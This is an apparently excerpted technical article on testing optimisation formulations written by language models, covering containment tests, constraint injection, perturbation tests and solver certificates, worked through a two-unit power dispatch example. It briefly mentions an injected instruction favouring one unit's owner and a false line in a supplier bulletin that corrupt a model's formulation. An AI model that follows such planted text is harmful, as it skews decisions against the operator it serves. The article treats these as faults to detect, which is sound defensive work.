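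With whole-number variables, each of these optimisations can be as hard as the original problem. When all variables are yes/no, Zhu and Xu's system tries every combination, which is feasible for their five-variable example but soon becomes impossible as variables are added. For other whole-number variables, it does not determine whether containment holds. For each language model, between 35 and 70 attempts reached the two-minute time limit.

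The operator can save time by first ignoring the whole-number requirement. This enlarges the feasible region, so a pass still proves that no plan exceeds the limit, but a failure may be a false alarm. Suppose the units run only in steps of 25 megawatts and the language model copies unit B's rating as 95 instead of 80. Without the steps, b can reach 95 and the test fails. With them, b can't exceed 75, so the error is harmless for now. The solver can also stop before finding the exact maximum, as soon as it finds a plan beyond the limit or proves that there isn't one.

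Finding a fault is often much quicker than proving there is none. In *On Testing Constraint Programs*, Lazaar, Gotlieb and Lebbah (2010) tested programs that developers had rewritten for speed against the simple model they started from. For each constraint in the simple model, their tool searches for a solution of the rewritten program that breaks it. They tried it on the Golomb ruler problem, in which no two pairs of marks may be the same distance apart. With eight marks and this rule disabled, the tool took less than six seconds to find a ruler with marks at 0, 1, 26 and 27, which breaks the rule. After they restored the rule, the tool took about three hours to certify the program, and the certificate was valid only for rulers with eight marks. Computers and solvers have improved since 2010, but finding a fault is still quicker than proving there is none. An operator with a large mixed-integer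 problem may therefore get a quick warning if a constraint is missing, but may not be able to get proof that the formulation is complete.

### Testing in both directions

A formulation can pass the containment test and still exclude good plans. The spurious rule b ≥ 40 shrinks the feasible region, and every plan left in it satisfies the invariants. To find such a rule, the operator can reverse the test and check how far a plan that satisfies the invariants can violate each of the formulation's constraints. The invariants allow b to be as low as 30, so b ≥ 40 excludes valid plans. The reversed test thus detects the injected instruction that favoured unit B's owner, which the plan check misses.

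The reverse test also flags constraints that belong in the formulation, such as a symmetry-breaking constraint between identical trucks or a cap of 74.999 that the operator chose as a safety margin. Someone has to decide whether each flagged constraint belongs. Auxiliary variables make the test harder because the tester has to show that suitable values for them exist. Zhu and Xu's system has a separate comparison for this case, but it never produced a conclusive result.

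If both tests pass, the two feasible regions are the same. *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs* (2024) describes using an SMT solver to run this check in systems that generate formulations. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The paper warns that such solvers can fail on nonlinear and very complex problems.

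*SOVER* uses SMT solvers in the same way, and also checks that both formulations rank plans in the same order. One of its examples is a workshop with 100 machine hours that makes desks and bookshelves. Each item takes an hour, a desk earns 50 and a bookshelf 30, and the workshop can sell at most 70 bookshelves. The best plan is 100 desks with or without the limit on bookshelves, so comparing optimal values would not reveal that one formulation had left the limit out. An SMT solver can reveal it by producing a plan with 71 bookshelves, which only the formulation without the limit permits.

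In 243 pairs of formulations, one formulation lacked constraints that didn't bind at the optimum. *SOVER* correctly reported a difference in 241 of these pairs, and the earlier system EquivaMap did so in 197 when the same researchers ran it. EquivaMap has a language model propose a mapping between the variables, then tests whether an optimal solution of one formulation is also optimal in the other, so it can miss constraints that don't affect the optimum. A language model with a plain prompt got all 243 right, but on 243 other pairs that were equivalent and differed only in their variables, it recognised just one as equivalent.

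The SMT check took an average of 0.03 seconds per pair, and the language model's mapping took almost all of the remaining seven seconds. These were small textbook problems, and the researchers expect the running time to grow exponentially on industrial models with thousands of whole-number variables.

All of these comparisons use one set of data or one problem size. Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, aim for a proof that covers all data. A language-model agent translates both formulations into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and tries to prove that one is a valid reformulation of the other. For the two units, no such proof could exist if unit A's rating were missing, because the omission matters once the cap rises to 100. The containment test can't reveal this with today's data.

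Their results suggest that tests on single data sets miss real errors. They found five invalid constraints among those that another system, EvoCut, had proposed to speed up solvers. One forbids three-stop loops through the first city on a travelling salesman's tour. This is harmless with more than three cities, because a complete tour can't be a three-stop loop, but with exactly three it rules out valid tours. They also found four reformulations from another study that were wrong or lacked a necessary assumption.

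A Lean proof applies to the operator's rules only if they were translated correctly, so somebody should compare the Lean version with the original rules. An agent's failure to find a proof doesn't show that none exists.

### Constraint injection

Instead of examining the whole feasible region, a tester can try a few chosen plans on the formulation. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Objective Equivalence*, developed a method of this kind, called constraint injection, for vehicle routing. In these problems, vehicles leave a depot, serve customers and usually return, at the lowest total cost. The method works as follows:

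1. An expert writes a correct program for each type of routing problem, and random data turn it into a specific problem.
2. A simple rule builds one feasible plan, mostly by sending each vehicle to the nearest customer it can still serve.
3. Small edits turn this plan into several bad ones, each of which breaks one class of constraint. The expert's program has to accept the feasible plan and reject every bad one, or the problem is thrown out.
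4. The tester takes the language model's program, leaves its constraints alone and replaces its objective with a constant.
5. For each plan in turn, the tester adds constraints that fix which customer follows which, then has the solver look for any feasible solution.
6. The program passes if the solver finds a solution for the feasible plan and none for any of the bad ones.

If the program rejects the feasible plan, it contains a spurious constraint. If it accepts a bad plan, the constraint that plan breaks is missing or wrong. Each bad plan breaks only one class of constraint, because a program could reject a plan that broke two classes even if it lacked the constraint for one of them.

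An operator can do the same with the plans used to test the checker. A formulation without the emissions cap accepts a = 80, b = 20, and one without unit B's rating accepts a = 15, b = 85. A formulation with the spurious rule b ≥ 40 rejects a = 70, b = 30. This takes far less computation than the containment test, because fixing most of the variables leaves the solver little to search.

The missing constraint in the main example of Luo and colleagues is subtour elimination, which prevents closed loops of customers that never pass through the depot and that no vehicle could therefore reach. One of their layouts shows that omitting it can leave the optimal value unchanged. Six customers sit at the corners of a regular hexagon, the depot lies halfway along one side, and there is one vehicle. If each side is 20 long, the route from the depot around all six corners and back is 120. A loop around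 the corners that skips the depot is also 120, and nothing shorter satisfies the remaining constraints. A program without subtour elimination therefore reports the correct optimal value. The solver might even return the correct route, and then a plan check would find nothing wrong either. Injection exposes the omission by fixing a detached loop, which the faulty program accepts.

A tester sometimes has to change the data to create a bad plan. If every vehicle has plenty of spare capacity, moving one customer won't overload any of them. In one example, two vehicles carry 14.5 and 16.1, and moving a customer from the second to the first changes the loads to 18.0 and 12.6. The tester sets the vehicle capacity to 17.48, so the original plan still fits but the edited one overloads the first vehicle.

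The tester also has to require each route to use a single vehicle. If it fixed only the order of the customers, the solver could assign consecutive legs of the overloaded route to different vehicles, so that neither exceeds 17.48. A program with a correct capacity constraint would then appear to accept an overloaded vehicle, and the tester would wrongly call it faulty. If all vehicles are identical, the tester can require the same vehicle for every leg between customers on a route without naming it, but if they differ, it has to name the vehicle, because a load of 18.0 may fit in a larger truck.

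Injection can miss small errors in a limit. If the program has a capacity of 17.9 instead of 17.48, it still accepts the original plan and rejects the load of 18.0. A formulation with an emissions cap of 76 instead of 75 also still rejects a = 80, b = 20. To catch that error, the operator would need a bad plan closer to the limit, such as a = 71, b = 29, which emits 75.5. The containment test doesn't have this weakness, because it would report that the formulation allows emissions of up to 76.

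### How much injection finds

Luo and colleagues used injection to filter programs that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 had written as training examples. Of the 7,347 programs that reached the correct optimal value, 550 (7.5 per cent) failed injection: 450 accepted a bad plan and 100 rejected the feasible one. Plans with a detached loop or an unserved customer revealed most of the omissions (268). Another 56 involved time windows and 30 involved vehicle capacity.

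These programs solved small problems with at most 12 customers, so the rate may not hold for an operator's formulations. It is still good evidence that capable language models omit constraints without changing the optimal value. Zhu and Xu report no false acceptances of this kind when they strictly compare optimal values, but their system could have missed some because it reached no verdict on the feasible region in most attempts.

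VRPCoder, a small model with 8 billion parameters that writes routing programs, was trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate the 6,797 programs that had passed both checks. It then wrote its own programs and received a reward based on whether they ran, whether they reached the correct optimal value, and what share of the injected plans they classified correctly.

To measure the result, Luo and colleagues built VRPBench, a set of 700 routing problems that experts verified. It has four parts:

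| Source of the problems | Number | VRPCoder | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, same 18 problem types as in training | 310 | 96.13% | 95.81% |
| Generated, three new combinations of familiar rules | 66 | 96.97% | 89.39% |
| Written by experts from public routing data | 74 | 93.24% | 91.89% |
| Taken from other benchmarks | 250 | 88.00% | 96.40% |
| All | 700 | 93.00% | 95.00% |

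Before training, the same small model solved 0.57 per cent. To find out how much of the improvement came from injection, Luo and colleagues repeated the training with injection removed from the reward but the 550 faulty programs still in the training data. After the first stage, the model scored 88.43 per cent with injection and 85.57 without it, a gain of 2.86 percentage points. After both stages, it scored 93.00 with injection and 89.00 without it, a gain of 4.00 points. On 700 problems, those gains amount to 20 and 28 more correct answers. The largest gain after both stages, 7.6 points, was on the problems from other benchmarks, which differ most from the training data.

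Oddly, given the paper's argument, VRPBench counts an answer as correct if the program reaches the correct optimal value, and doesn't run injection on the final programs. Some of the 93 per cent counted as correct may therefore lack a constraint that didn't bind. For an operator, the 550 rejected programs are more useful evidence than the benchmark score, because injection found problems in them that checking the optimal value had missed.

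### What injection leaves untested

Injection requires preparation for every type of problem. Luo and colleagues needed an expert's program for each of the 18 problem types in training, 12 kinds of edit to produce the bad plans, and rules for holding a plan fixed inside a generated program. They regard this as a one-off effort for each family of constraints, but have tested the method only on vehicle routing. An operator who already has an invariant set and test plans for the checker has done much of this work.

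Even within routing, injection doesn't cover every rule. The tester mostly leaves the legs to and from the depot free, so it can miss a mistake in the rules for leaving or returning unless the mistake also changes the optimal value. It also doesn't test soft time windows, because arriving late only adds a penalty and never makes a plan infeasible.

Testing a few sample plans can also miss errors that arise only when constraints interact. Suppose demand falls to 90 and the generated code applies the emissions cap only while unit B is switched on. The tester fixes a = 85, b = 5, which emits 78.5, and the program correctly rejects it. But the program would accept a = 90, b = 0 because unit B is off, even though this plan emits 81. The containment test would find this plan, since it searches every combination of outputs and switches for the highest emissions.

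## What can be learned by changing the data and solving again?

The containment test needs the operator's limits in a form a solver can read. Some operators have them only as text, such as a permit that sets the emissions cap or a data sheet with a unit's rating. They can still test a formulation by changing one of its numbers and solving again, because the number's role determines how a correct formulation must respond.

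Suppose the operator of the two units sets the emissions cap to zero. Both units emit whenever they run, so no plan can meet demand, and a correct formulation becomes infeasible. If the formulation omitted the cap, the change has no effect, and the solver still returns a = 90, b = 10 at a cost of 2,300. The operator can tell this is wrong just by knowing that the units can't run without emissions.

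The method can also find omissions that don't affect today's plan. A formulation that omits unit B's rating still returns the right plan, a = 70, b = 30. If the operator sets that rating to zero, a correct formulation has no feasible plan, because the emissions cap limits unit A to 83.3 megawatts. The faulty one still returns a cost of 2,900, with unit B producing 30.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that metamorphic testing checks relations between several runs of a program, which helps when nobody knows the correct output of any single run. In one of the survey's examples, a program classifies the mood of a sentence, and replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change the classification.

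This test works only if the formulation loads its numbers from a data file. If the cap of 75 is written into the code instead, changing it in the file has no effect, and the test reports the cap as missing. That result is still useful, because a hard-coded limit will cause an error as soon as the operator changes the real one.

### ReLoop's perturbation tests

The ReLoop system, which Lian and colleagues introduced in February 2026, automates such tests. A language model first writes the formulation in four stages: it analyses the problem, writes the mathematics, writes the code and looks for omissions. ReLoop then runs the code, has the language model rewrite it if it crashes or finds no feasible plan, and finally runs the perturbation tests.

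For these tests, the language model lists up to ten constraints and ten cost or revenue terms that the description calls for, and names the number behind each. ReLoop changes these numbers one at a time, by extreme amounts. It multiplies a capacity by 0.001, a demand by 100 and any other limit by 0.01. In the objective, it multiplies a cost by 0.001 and a revenue by 100. It then solves again and compares the new optimal value with the old one:

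- If the value changes by less than 5 per cent, the constraint or term is probably missing. ReLoop issues a warning and asks the language model for a repair.
- If it changes by 5 to 30 per cent, the result is uncertain. ReLoop records it but leaves the code alone.
- If it changes by more than 30 per cent, the constraint or term counts as present. A constraint also counts as present if the problem becomes infeasible.

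If the two-unit formulation lacks the emissions cap, reducing the cap to 0.075 in the data has no effect, and ReLoop issues a warning. If the formulation includes the cap, the same change makes the problem infeasible, and the formulation passes.

A pass shows only that the number has some effect. For example, the formulation that replaces the cap with a charge of 40 per unit of excess emissions passes, even though it lets the solver exceed the cap. When the cap drops to 0.075, the total cost including penalties rises from 2,700 to about 5,700, far more than the 30 per cent threshold. A formulation with swapped emissions coefficients also passes.

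ReLoop guards against bad repairs in several ways. It makes at most three attempts and tells the language model not to change anything in the uncertain range. It also restores the earlier code if a repair causes a crash, worsens the solver's status or changes the optimal value by more than 4 per cent.

The last guard can undo a correct repair. Adding the missing emissions cap to the two-unit formulation raises the cost from 2,300 to 2,900 (26 per cent), so under the rule as Lian and colleagues describe it, ReLoop would go back to the formulation without the cap. But the warning stays in its output, and an operator who reads it can still act on it.

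*OptiLoop* (2026) applies similar tests to optimisation agents that coordinate their plans through prices. It grades the tests by how much a failure proves. It treats a plan that moves in the wrong direction when prices change as a hard failure, but reports a plan that looks inconsistent with demand for information only.

### What happened on RetailOpt-190

To test ReLoop, Lian and colleagues built RetailOpt-190, a benchmark of 190 problems in which a retailer decides what to order and when. They wrote 38 scenarios and gave each five sets of numbers. The basic scenario has three products, five distribution centres and 20 periods, and the others add features such as delivery delays, minimum orders, returns or transfers between centres. The rules interact, since a short shelf life limits how much stock is usable and a small warehouse limits how early the retailer can order.

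The reference values come from formulations that experts wrote by hand. For most problems, a generated formulation counts as correct if its optimal value is within 0.01 per cent of the reference. DeepSeek-V3.2 returned a feasible plan for 91.1 per cent of the problems but the correct value for only one problem (0.5 per cent).

The next table shows the effect of adding ReLoop's components one at a time. Lian and colleagues used 203 problems from MAMO-ComplexLP, an older benchmark with shorter problems.

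| Method | Claude Opus 4.6, RetailOpt-190: feasible | Correct | DeepSeek-V3.2, RetailOpt-190: feasible | Correct | Claude, MAMO: correct | DeepSeek, MAMO: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 72.1% | 22.6% | 91.1% | 0.5% | 70.4% | 60.1% |
| Four-stage prompt | 93.7% | 31.1% | 53.2% | 3.7% | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| … and repair of failed runs | 99.5% | 31.1% | 97.4% | 5.8% | 75.4% | 60.6% |
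| … and perturbation tests | 100.0% | 31.1% | 97.4% | 5.8% | 79.8% | 62.6% |

ReLoop's main result is a rise in correctness from 22.6 to 31.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the five models tested. All of that rise came from the four-stage prompt. The perturbation tests didn't make any more of the RetailOpt-190 formulations correct for either model. About two thirds of Claude's feasible plans still came from wrong formulations.

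The tests did help on MAMO-ComplexLP. They corrected 11 of Claude's formulations and spoiled 2, and they corrected 4 of DeepSeek's without spoiling any.

Lian and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of error. On the shorter problems, language models often leave out a single constraint or cost, which the tests are designed to detect. On RetailOpt-190, they more often write a complete formulation of a slightly different problem. In one scenario, the retailer may use premium stock to serve customers who wanted the basic product, but not the reverse. In pilot tests, four leading language models got this rule wrong about 35 per cent of the time. If a formulation reverses the rule, the costs and capacities still affect the optimal value, so the formulation passes every test.

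The benchmark may also count some reasonable formulations as wrong. On 40 problems about scarce resources or extreme conditions, none of the five models gave a correct answer, with or without ReLoop. These problems may be too hard, but their descriptions may also allow a different reading from the reference.

### When no response means nothing is wrong

Even in a correct formulation, a number can have no effect. Suppose demand on the two units falls to 50. Unit A supplies all of it, at a cost of 1,000. ReLoop then reduces unit B's rating from 80 to 0.08. Unit B isn't running, so the cost stays at 1,000, and the correct formulation gets a warning. A formulation without the rating gives the same two results, so no threshold can separate the two formulations.

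In an analysis published in July 2026, Li and Hai prove that no threshold makes the test both sound, meaning free of false alarms, and useful. For any threshold above zero, they construct correct formulations that the test always flags. One has a demand of 1 and a total capacity of 1,000. Multiplying the capacity by 0.001 leaves 1, which still meets the demand, so the optimal value doesn't change and the test raises a false alarm. With a threshold of zero, the test never raises an alarm, because no change can be smaller than zero.

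ReLoop leaves the code alone when the value changes by 5 to 30 per cent, because Lian and colleagues recognised that small changes can be ambiguous. They argue that a false alarm is worse than a missed error because it triggers a repair that may damage working code. They report that accuracy varied by less than 1 per cent when they moved the lower threshold between 1 and 10 per cent and the upper one between 20 and 50 per cent.

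This buffer zone doesn't answer the criticism, because changing an abundant capacity produces a response of exactly zero, which is below the zone wherever its edges are set. That may also be why moving the thresholds made so little difference.

A false alarm in ReLoop often does no lasting harm, which is the better defence of it. ReLoop never discards a working formulation because of a warning, and its guards reverse many bad repairs. Its 11 corrections and 2 regressions on MAMO-ComplexLP support this.

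False alarms do more harm when a pipeline rejects the flagged formulations. Li and Hai had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, write eight formulations for each of 644 easy problems. Taking the most common optimal value among the eight gave the right answer for 43.6 per cent of the problems. This fell to 29.8 per cent when a threshold test first removed the formulations it flagged.

An outside test of ReLoop's repairs was less favourable. In *ORSMT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses SMT solvers to compare a language model's mathematics with its code. They took 1,905 cases in which the two provably differed and had Qwen2.5-14B revise the code once, using ReLoop's comments. In the 951 cases where they could compare every constraint, the number of programs lacking a constraint from the mathematics rose from 415 to 523 after the revision. Of the 256 programs whose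 constraints had matched the mathematics before the revision, 150 no longer matched afterwards.

Some of these changes may be improvements, since the mathematics can be wrong too. The figures also cover proposed repairs before any guard has rejected the bad ones. Revisions guided by Zhang and colleagues' own system also increased the number of programs with missing constraints, from 415 to 462, so part of the damage probably comes from letting a small language model rewrite code at all.

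### Tests that a correct formulation always passes

Li and Hai avoid false alarms by testing only where theory determines the response. They assign every number in the description one of six roles: capacity, requirement, rate, cost, reward or share of a total. They also label each number that belongs to a particular activity with that activity's name. In the two-unit problem, 75 is a capacity, 100 is a requirement, 0.9 is a rate for unit A and 20 is a cost for unit A. The roles don't specify how to write the constraints.

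The table shows the main tests for a problem that minimises cost, applied to the two units.

| Test | Change to the data | Required response | Two-unit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Loosen one limit | The cost doesn't rise | If the cap's inequality is flipped, raising the cap from 75 to 90 raises the cost from 2,300 to 2,925. |
| Curvature | Solve at three evenly spaced values of a limit | The middle cost is at most the average of the other two | Caps of 75, 85 and 95 correctly give 2,900, 2,300 and 2,300. |
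| Crush | Set a capacity to zero, or a requirement very high | The problem becomes infeasible | If the cap is missing, a cap of zero still gives 2,300. |
| Prohibitive price | Make one activity extremely expensive | The cost is the same as without that activity | At a demand of 50, removing unit A gives 2,500. If the objective omits unit A's cost, raising that cost leaves the total at 0. |
| No requirements | Set every requirement to zero | The cost is exactly zero | With the spurious rule b ≥ 40, the cost is 2,000. |
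| Exchange | Swap all the numbers of two similar activities | The cost stays the same | If the code divides unit A's emissions rate by ten, the cost changes from 2,300 to about 2,523. |

The direction test works because loosening a limit, like removing a constraint, can only enlarge the feasible region. Tightening a limit has the opposite effect. Similar rules apply to costs and rates. For example, raising unit A's emissions rate can never lower the cost.

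The curvature test relies on averaging plans. The average of the best plans for caps of 75 and 95 satisfies a cap of 85, and its cost is the average of their costs. The best plan for a cap of 85 therefore costs no more than that. This reasoning can fail when variables must be whole numbers, so Li and Hai drop that requirement for this test.

Giving an activity a very high price has the same effect as removing it, because the solver stops using it. At a demand of 50, the solver stops using unit A once unit A costs more than 50 per megawatt. The test applies only if the remaining activities can do the job alone. At a demand of 100, neither unit can meet the demand alone, so the test doesn't run. The price must also be high enough, so Li and Hai solve at two very high prices to check that the result no longer changes. They show that data with extreme cost ratios can still cause a false alarm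 unless the test uses even higher prices.

With no requirements to meet, doing nothing is allowed and has zero cost. Swapping all the numbers of units A and B only changes their names, so the plan swaps what it assigns to each unit and the total cost stays the same.

The crush test replaces ReLoop's threshold with a prior check. The tester first sets the capacity to zero and solves the declared constraints, a trusted statement of the rules. If a plan still exists, as it does for unit B's rating at a demand of 50, the tester skips the test. If no plan exists, the formulation must also be infeasible to pass. The test also catches the emissions charge that ReLoop accepted as a cap, because a charge adds to a plan's cost but never makes the plan infeasible.

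Li and Hai prove that, in exact arithmetic, a formulation that uses every number in its stated role and meets the declared constraints passes every test. An alarm therefore proves a fault, as long as the roles and declared constraints are right, but a formulation that passes may still be wrong. Each alarm includes the number and the response that revealed the fault.

They add four tests that hold for any linear or mixed-integer formulation, whether or not it is correct. For example, tripling every cost must triple the optimal value, and deleting a constraint must never make that value worse. These tests can't detect a wrong formulation, but they catch code that misreports what the solver found.

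### How many errors the tests find

Li and Hai started with 326 correct formulations from NL4OPT, a benchmark of short word problems, and planted a single error in each of 6,947 copies. They ran their tests with and without the declared constraints. For comparison, they ran their own version of ReLoop's threshold test, without its repair steps. The table shows the share of formulations each method flagged.

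| Planted error | Li and Hai's tests, with declared constraints | Without declared constraints | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the 326 correct formulations) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Omitted constraint | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Flipped inequality | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Limits of two constraints swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Missing objective term | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
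| Minimising instead of maximising, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| Redundant constraint added | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

The threshold test has high detection rates partly because it flags more than half of all cases. It detects 56.4 per cent of reversed objectives, which is barely above its false-alarm rate, so it gives almost no information about that error. It is more useful for omitted constraints, because it detects 86.8 per cent of them, well above the false-alarm rate.

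Li and Hai's tests found 56.1 per cent of errors of the five core types (rows two to six of the table). Detecting errors in another group, which overlaps with the core group, depends on whether the data meet a test's precondition. The tests found 70.0 per cent of these when the tester could confirm the precondition and 23.5 per cent when it couldn't. They found all 270 omissions that met the crush test's precondition, but these were only about a third of the 846 planted.

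The tests can find errors that don't change the optimal value. They found 40.4 per cent of the 1,321 planted errors of this kind. A complete set of tests took about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds per formulation, although the problems were very small.

### Errors that the tests can't reveal

Li and Hai prove that the tests can't reveal a constraint that never binds at any of the tested values. Suppose the language model adds the spurious rule a + b ≤ 150. The invariants never allow more than about 128 megawatts in total, so the rule has no effect today. But if the operator expanded both units and demand rose to 160 megawatts, the rule would prevent them from meeting it. The tests also can't reveal a missing constraint if it wouldn't bind in any of them.

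A consistent unit error is also hard to find. If the code divides unit A's emissions rate by ten, the emissions constraint becomes 0.09a + 0.4b ≤ 75. The solver returns a = 90, b = 10, which actually emits 85, above the cap of 75. But a cap of zero still makes the problem infeasible, and raising unit A's rate still never lowers the cost, so tests of these two behaviours pass. Li and Hai prove that tests that change only one number can't detect this error when the preconditions come from the formulation, because the formulation responds in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

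The exchange test can detect it, because it moves unit B's numbers into the place where the code divides by ten. But the test needs a second activity with the same kinds of numbers. An operator with a single generator, or with a second one subject to different rules, would have nothing to exchange. This is why the tests found only 38.8 per cent of the numbers that had been multiplied by ten.

These tests also miss a limit that was copied incorrectly. If the language model misreads the emissions cap as 80 and the tests start from that same value, every response will be correct for a cap of 80.

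One blind spot is harmless. Multiplying the whole objective by two doubles the reported cost, but the best plan stays the same.

### When a language model assigns the roles

In the planted-error tests, the roles came from human annotations. An operator who has only text would normally use a language model to assign the roles. Li and Hai use one call to a language model to list the numbers and their roles, and a second call to write the formulation, which may refer to the numbers only by their labels.

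Without declared constraints, the tests found none of the omitted constraints. The crush test would have to use the formulation to decide whether a zero capacity should make the problem infeasible, so it could not detect a constraint that the formulation lacks. Li and Hai therefore leave out the crush test in this setting. This is a serious limitation for an operator who has only text, because omissions are the most important errors to find. ReLoop's test can still find omissions, but it also raises many false alarms.

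Labelling a number with the wrong role also brings back the false alarms. If the language model labels unit A's emissions rate, 0.9, as a capacity, the direction test passes only if raising it lowers the cost or leaves it unchanged. Raising the rate to 1.0 increases the cost from 2,900 to 3,250, as it should, so the test flags a correct formulation.

Li and Hai measured how often this happens with formulations written by Qwen2.5-7B. The tests flagged 155 of 562 formulations that had reached the correct optimal value. A language model assessed all 155 against the original problems. People then reviewed the cases it had labelled real violations or uncertain, and a sample of the rest.

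| What the review found | Formulations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The formulation misused a number, as the test reported | 5 | 3.2% |
| The role was wrong, but the formulation had another structural defect | 31 | 20.0% |
| The role was wrong and the formulation was faithful | 119 | 76.8% |

Only 23.2 per cent of the flags led to a formulation with a real defect, and in most of those cases the test had named the wrong defect. The guarantee of no false alarms still holds in a narrow sense, because the formulation and the assigned roles do disagree wherever there is a flag, but for an operator most of these alarms would be false.

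Li and Hai can remove most of these alarms by comparing each number's labelled role with its position in the formulation. A capacity should appear as the limit of a constraint, so if a number labelled as a capacity appears only as a coefficient, as 0.9 does, the tester skips the direction and curvature tests for it. This reduced the flags on formulations with the correct value from 155 to 13, but it also reduced the share of wrong formulations that the tests caught from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent.

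A language model asked to judge whether a formulation is right can find more errors than tests based on the declared constraints, but it also rejects some correct formulations. Li and Hai compared the two methods on a sample of 132 planted errors and 60 correct formulations. The majority of five verdicts from DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 93.2 per cent of the errors and wrongly rejected 11.7 per cent of the correct formulations. Their own tests, which use the declared constraints, caught 47.7 per cent of the errors and rejected no correct formulations. Li and Hai suggest dealing with the proven faults first and treating the language model's other objections as advice.

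ReLoop depends on a language model in a similar way, since the model that writes the formulation also lists the constraints to test. If the model overlooks the emissions cap in both steps, ReLoop never changes the cap and issues no warning. The false line in the fuel supplier's bulletin could have the same effect.

An operator who knows the units can avoid this dependence by writing a few expected responses by hand. For example, there should be no feasible plan if the emissions cap is zero or if either unit's rating is zero, and the cost should be zero if demand is zero. Checking each expectation takes one run of the solver. However, the operator has to review the list when the data change. At a demand of 80, unit A can supply everything within the emissions cap, so the problem should remain feasible even if unit B's rating is zero.

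## What does a solver's certificate prove, and about which problem?

Tests that compare optimal values assume that the solver found the true optimum every time. If the solver supplies a certificate, the operator can confirm this without solving the problem again. The plan check shows whether a plan is permitted, and the certificate proves that no permitted plan has a better objective value.

### Proving that no plan is cheaper

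For the two units, the proof needs only the demand rule and the emissions cap. Multiplying the demand rule by 74 and the cap by 60 gives:

74a + 74b ≥ 7,400
54a + 24b ≤ 4,500

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves:

20a + 50b ≥ 2,900

The left side is the cost, so every plan that satisfies both rules costs at least 2,900. The plan a = 70, b = 30 costs exactly that, so it is optimal.

The certificate is this plan together with the multipliers 74 and 60. A checker confirms that the plan satisfies the rules and that neither multiplier is negative, since a negative one would reverse an inequality. It then uses the multipliers to combine the rules and compares the result with the plan's cost. According to Cheung and colleagues, duality theory guarantees that suitable multipliers exist for every linear program with an optimal plan.

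The multipliers also show how much the total cost changes when the limit in each rule changes by one unit. Raising the cap by one unit saves 60, which is why miscopying it as 76 lowered the cost from 2,900 to 2,840. One more megawatt of demand adds 74.

A solver that stops too early can't supply such a proof. If it returned a = 60, b = 40 at a cost of 3,200 and reported this plan as optimal, no multipliers could combine the operator's rules into a bound of 3,200, because a cheaper plan exists.

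### A valid proof about the wrong problem

Suppose the language model omits the emissions cap. The solver returns a = 90, b = 10 at 2,300, and it can prove that this plan is optimal too. Fifty times the demand rule is 50a + 50b ≥ 5,000, and thirty times unit A's rating is 30a ≤ 2,700. Subtracting the second from the first gives 20a + 50b ≥ 2,300. The proof is correct, but the plan breaks the operator's emissions cap.

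A certificate checker can miss this because the certificate comes with its own copy of the problem. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, a SCIP certificate file contains the problem statement, the solution with its claimed bounds, and the derivation that proves them. If the solver received a formulation without the cap, the problem statement in the file lacks it too, and a checker that reads only this file will accept the certificate.

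The operator should therefore build a separate problem file from the invariant set and the operator's own prices, and check the certificate against that file. The checker takes every rule the proof uses from the operator's file. The table shows the results for six formulations.

| Formulation | Plan and cost | Solver's proof | Does the plan pass? | Bound from the operator's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
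| Correct | a = 70, b = 30; 2,900 | 74 × demand − 60 × cap | yes | 2,900 |
| Rating of unit B omitted | a = 70, b = 30; 2,900 | 74 × demand − 60 × cap | yes | 2,900 |
| Cap omitted | a = 90, b = 10; 2,300 | 50 × demand − 30 × rating of A | no | 2,300 |
| Cap copied as 80 | a = 80, b = 20; 2,600 | 74 × demand − 60 × cap | no | 2,900 |
| Cap copied as 70 | a = 60, b = 40; 3,200 | 74 × demand − 60 × cap | yes | 2,900 |
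| Spurious rule b ≥ 40 | a = 60, b = 40; 3,200 | 20 × demand + 30 × spurious rule | yes | none, because b ≥ 40 isn't an invariant |

If the language model omits the cap, the bound of 2,300 still holds for the operator's problem, because demand and unit A's rating are invariants. But the plan fails, so the operator still has to check it.

The certificate is most useful for the plan a = 60, b = 40, which satisfies every invariant but costs 300 too much. If the cap was miscopied as 70, the same multipliers applied to the real cap give a lower bound of only 2,900, so the operator sees a gap of 300 between the bound and the plan's cost. If the extra cost comes from the rule b ≥ 40, which isn't in the operator's file, the checker rejects the proof for relying on it and can name the rule.

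If the multipliers combine the operator's rules into a bound that equals the plan's cost, and the plan satisfies those rules, then the plan is optimal for the operator's problem. This holds even if the language model's code passed the certificate along or made up the multipliers, so the operator doesn't have to trust their source.

An operator with a complete problem file could give it to a solver and skip the language model, which would be the better choice for the two units. Checking a certificate makes more sense when the language model's formulation can be solved much faster than the operator's own, or when it includes temporary requests. For example, if an engineer wants unit B to run at 40 megawatts or more for a test on Tuesday, a proof that uses b ≥ 40 doesn't indicate a fault, but it does show that the request is raising the cost.

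### When a plan check is enough to prove optimality

Sometimes the operator can establish optimality without a certificate. Suppose the formulation has the right objective and its only faults are omitted constraints. If a plan is optimal for this formulation and satisfies every invariant, it is also optimal for the operator's problem.

This follows because the formulation permits every plan that satisfies the invariants, so none of those plans can be cheaper than the solver's. The same argument applies when a limit is too loose, such as a rating of 95 for unit B instead of 80.

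The result also holds for nearly optimal plans. Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, note that commercial solvers by default accept a relative gap from the optimum of 0.0001 to 0.01 per cent. A plan within that gap of the formulation's optimum is at least as close to the operator's optimum, because adding the missing constraints cannot reduce the lowest possible cost.

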